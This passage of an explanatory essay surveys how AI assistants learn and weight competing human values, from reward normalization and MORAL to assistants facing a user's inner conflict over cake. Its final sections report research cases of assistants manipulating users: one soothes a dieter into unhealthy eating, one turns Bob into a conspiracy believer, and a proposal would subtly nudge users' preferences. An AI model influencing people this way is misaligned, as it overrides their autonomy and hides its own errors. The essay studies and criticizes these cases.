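With separate heads, a user could change the model's behaviour only slightly by adjusting the weights. In mathematics, where the components were accuracy and engaging explanations, moving all the weight from accuracy to engagement lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.727 and raised engagement from 0.867 to 0.884. Shen and colleagues describe this as smooth control with limited interference, but the small changes may instead mean that the two heads had learned nearly the same behaviour.

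Choosing among drafts produced larger effects. The model writes five versions of its next step, a scoring model rates each for one component, and the program keeps the highest-rated version. This method was tried on tutoring conversations about Python programming, which come closest to the student's situation.

| Tutor's drafts chosen for | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.34 |
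| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Engagement | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Selecting for accuracy made the tutor less engaging, but selecting for engagement did not reduce its accuracy. A program simulated the student's next turn and a trained model scored it, so the figures don't show whether real students would learn more. The training data did include real students' ratings of how much the tutoring had helped them understand. This meaning of engagement differs from Twitter's and is much closer to what a student would endorse afterwards.

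### How normalizing the rewards sets the weights

Reward models produce scores on arbitrary scales, so designers normally rescale the scores before adding them. In a common form of training, the language model writes several answers to the same question, and the program adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Whether the program adds the rewards before or after this rescaling affects what the model learns.

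In *GDPO* (2026), Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues point out a problem with adding rewards before rescaling them. Suppose two answers are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the first answer wins on one reward and both answers get 0 on the other, the totals are 1 and 0. If the first answer wins on both, the totals are 2 and 0. Rescaling turns both pairs of totals into +1 and −1, so the model gets no extra credit for satisfying both rewards. Liu and colleagues instead rescale each reward separately and then add the results, which still gives +1 and −1 in the first case but gives +2 and −2 in the second. They report that this worked better than the usual order in tasks involving mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

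Rescaling each reward separately also changes the trade-off. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 0.50 for honesty, and another scores 4 and 0.52. With equal weights on the raw scores, the first wins by 8.50 to 4.52. If the program rescales each component within the pair, the first answer gets +1 for helpfulness and −1 for honesty, the second gets the reverse, and they tie. A difference of 0.02 in honesty now offsets a difference of 4 in helpfulness. That may be right if honesty scores always lie close together, but if the 0.02 is an error by the reward model, noise now counts as much as the difference in helpfulness.

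The program also rescales the scores separately for each question. Even if the designers assign equal weights to honesty and helpfulness, the effective weights also depend on how much the model's answers to that question differ, so they can change during training as the answers become more alike.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

All of these language models started with components and weights that people had chosen, but a machine can learn both. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) built an early example, MORAL, for simulated agents on a grid.

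MORAL first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward component from the demonstrations of each of several experts. It then learns how to weight the components by having a person repeatedly choose the better of two stretches of its behaviour. After each choice, it updates the probability of every combination of weights by Bayes' rule.

To keep the number of questions low, MORAL selects the pair for which either answer would rule out the most candidate weights. Asking the student whether she prefers studying to tidying her desk would reveal little, because studying is at least as good on both components. Her choice between studying and the series would show which side of 0.625 her weight on enjoyment probably lies on. Before adding the learned components, MORAL divides each by the total that a policy imitating that component's expert collects, so that matching any of the experts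 counts as 1.

In one test, six people were lost in a burning building and the agent also had to put out a fire. The researchers programmed a reward for fighting the fire, and MORAL used 50 simulated demonstrations to learn a reward for helping people. A program answered MORAL's queries by always favouring the run that saved more people, using firefighting only to break ties.

| | People saved, out of 6 | Fire-fighting score | Comparisons used |
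|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| One reward model learned from comparisons | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

MORAL and the single reward model both learned to save people, but the single reward model largely neglected the fire. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the demonstrations and the programmed reward, and Peschl and colleagues acknowledge a similar advantage in their other test. The answers followed a strict order of priority, which a weighted sum can't express in general. In a world with only six people and 75 time steps, though, a large enough weight on saving people comes close to that order.

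In the other test, an agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles on a grid that also contained vases it could break. One expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. MORAL matched most of the priorities the researchers tried. They then had the program answer 25 questions by choosing whichever run broke more vases, and the agent still broke fewer as it trained. Both components penalized breaking vases, so no combination of positive weights could reward it. This protects the agent against a malicious user, but it also means a user can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

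MORAL is fairly sensitive to inconsistent answers. When one answer in ten was random, its behaviour moved noticeably further from the requested priorities. Even with three random answers in ten, the questions it chose still worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions that were answered perfectly.

### Asking about each value separately

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) also learn the components from comparisons. Their system asks each person which of two behaviours does better on a single value, such as which of two drives was safer, and which they prefer overall. It learns the reward components, which the whole society shares, from the single-value answers and the weights from the overall preferences. It then groups people with similar weights, works out a policy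 for each group, and asks further questions about the behaviour those policies produce.

This would mean asking the student which evening was more fun, which was better for the exam, and which she would choose. The first two answers keep the machine from treating a change in the weight she gives each value as a change in what she enjoys. The method assumes that people roughly agree about what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it.

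The researchers tested it on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 firefighters with five sets of weights balanced professionalism against saving lives no matter what. In the second, 28 drivers with 14 sets of weights balanced reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The table shows the share of new comparisons predicted correctly by the system and by an earlier method that learns from comparisons but doesn't look for groups.

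| | New system | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preference | 0.968 | 0.922 |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 0.967 | 0.863 |
| Firefighters: saving lives | 0.951 | 0.920 |
| Drivers: overall preference | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Drivers: reaching the destination | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| Drivers: safety | 0.883 | 0.750 |
| Drivers: comfort | 0.748 | 0.649 |

On average, the improvement is larger for the separate values than for overall preferences, mainly because of professionalism, safety and comfort. The earlier method predicted the drivers' choices almost as well, even though it misjudged a quarter of the comparisons about safety. So a system can predict what people prefer even when its components don't accurately measure the values they are named after. The new system still misjudges a quarter of the comparisons about comfort, which makes its weight on "comfort" a less reliable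 measure of how much comfort matters.

The learner found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true number, but only four to six groups of drivers, although the drivers had 14 sets of weights. It also sometimes learned two sets of weights that led to the same policy. Just under half of the learned firefighter groups had policies that were exactly Pareto-optimal by the true rewards, and most of the others came close.

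A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), presents a method for learning the weights individual agents give to different values. The agents include drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated, which makes the weights hard to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares more about speed or comfort.

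The weights in these experiments were learned from data, but the data came from programs that applied fixed weights with occasional errors. Each agent had its own weights, which did not change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future systems could switch between sets of weights under identifiable conditions. This would suit a student who has one set for weekdays and another for Saturdays. It would help less with a student who judges the same evening one way at eight o'clock and another way the next morning, because the system would have two sets of weights for that evening and no rule for choosing between them.

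## Which side of an inner conflict should an assistant serve?

Even if a machine learns how strongly each desire moves a person in the evening and the next morning, that doesn't determine which of those weights it should use when it acts for her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. To compare every answer on the same case, suppose that Alice is on a diet, gave her first instruction in January, and asks for cake at nine o'clock one evening in March.

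### Doing what she asks

The simplest answer is to order the cake. Alice knows things the assistant doesn't. Her doctor may have given her good news, or it may be her birthday. She is also the one who will eat the cake and live with the results.

The economic theory of revealed preference supports this policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory's promise as deriving what a person prefers directly from what she chooses. But Alice has made two choices, because her instruction in January was also a choice. Serving her choice therefore means serving her latest choice, and that needs a reason. The obvious one is that her latest choice draws on the most information. This is a good reason if Alice has learned something since January, but a poor one if she has only walked past a bakery.

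An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction can't hold Alice to an earlier one, and some people want that service. Bank customers in the Philippines, for example, locked up their own savings for no extra interest. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example with the more tempting cake, adding cake to a menu of salad lowered the menu's value by 3. If Alice has the same preferences, the obedient assistant leaves her 3 units worse off every evening, even though it does only what she asks.

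### Serving the self that reflects

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. Alice wants cake, but she may also want that craving not to decide what she eats. Frankfurt compared two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is happy to have it. An assistant that applied this distinction would refuse to order the cake if Alice resented her craving and order it if she didn't. However, Frankfurt was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, and did not propose a rule for helping people.

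Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, which leaves unexplained why Alice's wish about her craving should outrank the craving. Saying that she endorses the wish raises the same question about the endorsement. For a machine with a reward vector, somebody has to assign a weight to a second-order desire, just as to any other desire.

Another way to find the reflective self is to ask what Alice would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as a partial solution. It works well when she has a fact wrong. If she thinks the cake is sugar-free and it isn't, the assistant should tell her. But most dieters know what is in a cake, so telling them about the sugar wouldn't resolve their conflict.

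Imagining what a wiser Alice would want for herself can also mislead an assistant. With perfect information and self-control, she might order a slice of cake because she could stop after one, while the real Alice might finish the cake. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), avoids this problem by asking what the informed person would want her actual self to want. The wiser Alice could then enjoy her own slice and still advise the real Alice not to start.

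So far the reflective self has been the sensible one, but it can also be the harmful one. Suppose Alice has an eating disorder, and in January she told the assistant to hold her to 900 calories a day. She endorses that limit whenever she thinks about it, and she hates the hunger that interferes with it. She asks for cake because she is starving. The test of second-order desires favors the limit over the hunger, so by that test the assistant should refuse. But anyone who cared about her would order the cake. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that the personal rules people use against temptation can harden into compulsions.

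Isaiah Berlin described the political version of this danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Someone who claims to speak for a person's "real" self can ignore what she says and bully her in that self's name. An assistant could do the same by classifying each of Alice's protests as temptation, and it would then have no way to find out it was wrong.

An assistant that refuses Alice's request for cake may be accused of paternalism. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do something. The charge is fairly weak against an assistant that refuses because Alice asked it to, especially if she can still walk to the bakery, but much stronger against one that decides for itself that she would be better off without cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, add that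 attempts to remove the errors from people's choices assume that each person has a rational agent inside, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this. If they are right, there may be no fact about what an error-free Alice would choose.

### Combining all her preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's desires from her mistakes. Armstrong has proposed that a machine should combine the preferences on both sides of an inner conflict. He starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons someone makes within a limited mental picture, varying one thing and holding the rest constant. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich rather than poor." The machine would collect Alice's partial preferences by asking her short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual frame of mind, and would weight each one by its strength.

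These comparisons are part of how Alice thinks, so they give the machine evidence beyond her behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that counting them as her preferences is still an assumption.

The next step is to combine the comparisons into one utility function. Armstrong first tried giving each comparison its own utility function, with ½ for the better option, −½ for the worse one and 0 for everything else. He multiplied each function by its comparison's weight and added them up. He then showed why this fails, using five options labelled with letters. In a version with foods instead of letters, Alice has made five comparisons, each with a weight of 1. She prefers fruit to cake, fruit to biscuits, cake to biscuits, cake to crisps, and cake to a doughnut.

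| Option | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | Utility by adding up | Utility by Armstrong's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fruit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B, cake | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, biscuits | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.67 |
| D, crisps | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| E, doughnut | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Adding up the comparisons gives fruit and cake equal scores, although Alice preferred fruit the only time she compared them. Cake gets credit for beating crisps and the doughnut, which she never compared with fruit. If she also mentioned that she prefers cake to chocolate, cake would rise to 1.5 and the assistant would order it. The method also counts the same information twice. If she prefers fruit to cake and cake to biscuits, that already implies she prefers fruit to biscuits, and fruit scores 1 more than biscuits. If she also states that preference, the gap widens to 2.

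Armstrong's replacement treats each comparison as a request for a gap of a certain size. A comparison with weight w asks for the better option to be w above the worse one. The machine then picks the utility function U that minimizes the total of

w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

over all the comparisons. Armstrong calls this total the energy. With cake fixed at 0, crisps and the doughnut settle at −1, exactly where their comparisons ask them to be. Fruit, cake and biscuits can't all have what they ask for, because two gaps of 1 add up to 2 and the direct comparison asks for a gap of 1 between fruit and biscuits. The best compromise puts fruit and biscuits 4/3 apart with cake halfway between them. Beating chocolate would no longer help cake against fruit.

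This fixes the bookkeeping but does not resolve Alice's conflict. Suppose she prefers fruit to cake for health, with weight 3, and cake to fruit for taste, with weight 4. Minimizing the energy puts cake ahead by 1, the same result as simple addition.

A meta-preference, Armstrong's term for a preference about preferences, can change the result. In his scheme, a meta-preference can raise or lower the weights only of preferences below it in an ordering. If Alice wishes with a weight of 2 that taste mattered less to her, the weight on taste falls from 4 to 2 and she chooses fruit. If her wish has a weight of only 0.5, the weight on taste falls to 3.5 and she still chooses cake. A second-order desire therefore has influence but no automatic veto, so hunger can still outweigh a harsh plan to ignore it. However, the answer now depends on the exact weights, which nobody knows how to measure. Armstrong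 also leaves open how to handle meta-preferences that refer to themselves.

The scheme deals with false beliefs more neatly. If Alice wants cake because she thinks it will cheer her up, and it won't, the machine keeps her wish to be cheered up and discards her wish for cake.

Armstrong expects a weighted sum to produce compromises naturally, since desires rarely conflict completely. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive video games. But the student's half-and-half week, worth 4 on each component, lost under every weighting. A small slice would score highest for Alice only if it gave her enough of the pleasure and did little enough harm to her health.

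Armstrong proposed using standard machine learning to extend each partial preference to every possible situation. One reader objected that he valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't and assigned the problem to an earlier stage, in which the machine connects the symbols in someone's head to things in the world. That seems to me only to move the difficulty to another stage. Another reader argued that people have no "actual preferences" apart from a particular way of modelling them. On that view, once the designers have chosen a model of Alice and a method for learning her values, there are no separate true preferences to check the result against.

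### Leaving the conflict open

An assistant can sometimes help without deciding whose weights to use. Suppose it scores four snacks for enjoyment and health:

| Snack | Enjoyment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 0 |
| Small slice with fruit | 6 | 4 |
| Fruit | 3 | 6 |
| Biscuits | 3 | 2 |

Biscuits never score higher than fruit. The small slice with fruit has the highest weighted score whenever the weight on enjoyment is between 0.40 and 0.67. If Alice's weight is 0.45 in the morning and 0.60 in the evening, the assistant can suggest the small slice and be right both times. If her weights are 0.3 and 0.8 instead, fruit scores highest in the morning and cake in the evening.

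The assistant could then ask Alice. But she wants cake at nine in the evening and doesn't want it at breakfast, so the time of the question partly determines her answer. It would be better to ask her well in advance what the assistant should do when she changes her mind. She might choose a twenty-minute delay, after which it will order whatever she wants. That still somewhat favours her earlier plan, but it lets her override the plan if she still wants cake after the wait.

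Sometimes the evidence about what a person wants conflicts. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes another Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Learning from her words and learning from her behaviour may lead to confident but conflicting conclusions, at least one of which is wrong. Perhaps she mentioned toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she eats cake in moments of weakness.

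The usual way to combine two sources is to multiply their probabilities, but that can give a badly wrong answer here. Suppose that her words give toast 95%, cake 0.1% and pasta 4.9%, and her behaviour gives toast 0.1%, cake 95% and pasta 4.9%. Multiplying and rescaling gives pasta 56%, although each source gave it only 4.9%.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the machine became less certain. Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design or MIRD, builds a wider range of possible rewards in two steps:

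1. Choose a share b at random and simulate a batch of behaviour. A share b comes from an agent that pursues the first reward, and the rest from an agent that pursues the second.
2. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain the whole batch.

If b is 0.7 and the first reward favours toast, about seven meals in ten are toast. Under the softmax rule with η at 1, toast's reward must then be about 0.85 higher than cake's. Repeating this with other values of b gives a range of rewards, from that of a committed toast eater to that of a committed cake eater.

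Following any reward in this range provably gives Alice at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two original rewards. No method of this kind can guarantee more. Even so, if her behaviour is a terrible guide to what she wants, the outcome can still be very bad for her.

The range is more useful for deciding when to pause. In their toy kitchen, an agent can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or turn flour straight into pasta. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Making dough and then stopping is sensible because it gets some of the work done while keeping both cake and toast available.

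But if each source is wrong about its favourite, Alice may really want pasta, and making dough uses up the flour. MIRD doesn't protect against this, since neither original reward would lead to pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF also considers rewards that take some values from one source and some from the other, so it leaves the flour alone. The more ways of being wrong the assistant allows for, the less it gets done before it has to ask.

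Waiting also favors one side. If the assistant puts off choosing between a person's diet and their wish for a pastry until the bakery has closed, it has served the diet.

### Values without a common scale

All of these methods assume that health and pleasure can be traded at some rate, even if nobody knows what it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this assumption is sometimes false. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but it may not. Values that lack a common scale are called incommensurable.

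They cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences. They also accept that people willingly trade off values in narrow settings, such as weighing quality against price when buying groceries, but they object to applying one set of weights across a person's whole life.

Alice's case may not belong here. Someone facing a truly hard choice doesn't know which option is better, whereas Alice may know that fruit is better and want cake anyway. If she still can't say the next morning which would have been better, her values may lack a common scale, but if her uncertainty went away with the craving, it was probably temptation.

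Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want machines to learn the reasons behind a preference. If an assistant knew whether Alice avoids cake to manage her diabetes or to save money, it could tell whether she would welcome a sugar-free one.

They conclude that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. This fits ordinary life, where it would be outrageous for a waiter to refuse to bring Alice her cake, but a coach she had hired to refuse it would be failing at his job if he brought it. Alice and her request are the same in both cases, so evidence about her weights would not explain why the right response differs.

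A general-purpose assistant has no such settled role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good one would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and respect both her values and other people's. They also say that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, which favours refusing the cake, while their respect for her autonomy favours ordering it. These standards conflict as Alice's desires do, but people can debate them in public and settle the conflict before she faces the choice.

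### What a fiduciary would advise

The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or doctor, to act with loyalty and care towards the person whose interests they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes what this duty would require of a machine, without taking a position on which systems the law should cover.

A fiduciary's loyalty can follow one of two legal models. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the person's directions. Under the best-interests model, it has more discretion. Some legal scholars favour the best-interests model for digital services because users can't foresee everything a complicated system might do with their instructions. An email provider, for example, might keep deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. Holding Alice's cake order for a few minutes would be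 a similar precaution.

Under the best-interests model, a fiduciary has to consider Alice's interests only within its role, so the model doesn't license an assistant to run her life. Trust law narrows this duty further by letting trustees who invest someone's money follow a standard based on modern portfolio theory, without asking what would make that person happy. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether Alice should eat cake.

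Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary could advise people whose preferences are inconsistent over time. A machine could learn someone's rewards by assuming one level of patience, then recommend what a more patient person with the same rewards would choose. They compare this to an investment adviser who nudges a client to think about the long term.

The assumption about Alice's patience can change what an adviser recommends. Suppose the cake gives her 4 units of pleasure tonight and some harm tomorrow, and her choices suggest it is worth 1 to her overall. If the machine assumes her discount factor is 0.5, it infers a harm of 6, because 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. An adviser with a factor of 0.9 would value the cake at −1.4 and recommend against it. If the machine instead assumes her factor is 0.9, it infers a harm of only 3.33. Even an adviser who didn't discount at all would value the cake at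 0.67 and recommend it. As the results on non-identifiability showed, her choices may not be enough to determine which assumption is right.

Advice at least leaves the decision with Alice, so mistaken advice harms her less than a wrongful refusal would. The duty of loyalty would also forbid the assistant from recommending the cake because the bakery pays it a commission, which would be worse than bad advice.

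### When the help changes the person

An assistant that talks to Alice every day can change how much weight she gives to each of the desires it is trying to serve. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant whose training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and truly satisfied, which would have horrified her when she gave the instruction in January.

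To analyse such cases, they let the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his current reward function but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, as he feels them at each moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

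Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent this. A recommender optimized only for the next click may show clickbait, which influences users immediately and loses their trust later. With a longer horizon, the system would account for that loss, but it would also have time to influence users in slower ways.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The last column applies the weaknesses they identify to Alice.

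| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What could happen to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The assistant makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything before | It can change her in any way that she later approves of |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It holds her to January's diet after she has good reason to stop |
| Natural shifts | That of the selves she would have become without the assistant | It can't help her develop better preferences than she would have had anyway |
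| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | It may do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | It can still influence her, and it plans badly |
| Privileged reward | That of one self chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and may choose the tyrant |
| ParetoUD | That of every self she could become | It acts only if none of them would be worse off than without it |

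Optimizing initial reward has much the same fault as letting the first day's preferences decide everything. More surprisingly, it can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the man he becomes rates each step at −10.

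ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", is the paper's own proposal. The assistant may influence Alice only if every reward function she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks a Pareto-optimal one. This is the safest objective in the table, but often the least useful. In Bob's case, for example, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

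"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for Alice. It could mean that the assistant ignores her request, in which case she may go without cake, or that the assistant never existed, in which case she rings the bakery herself. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is difficult to define in practice.

They also point out that the numbers alone may not be enough to judge whether an influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers, −100 at first and +100 afterwards, could equally describe an assistant that talks Alice out of her guilt about food. That looks like manipulation if she has diabetes, but it may do her a great deal of good if she has an eating disorder.

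Armstrong's proposal has the same problem. He suggested that if the combined utility function seemed safe, people might want the machine to nudge their preferences subtly towards it, because they tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they really want. A reader replied that people who discovered this would rebel even more and trust the machine less. I think the reader's argument is stronger. Alice's objections are among the few signs that the assistant has misunderstood her, and weakening them makes its mistakes harder to detect.
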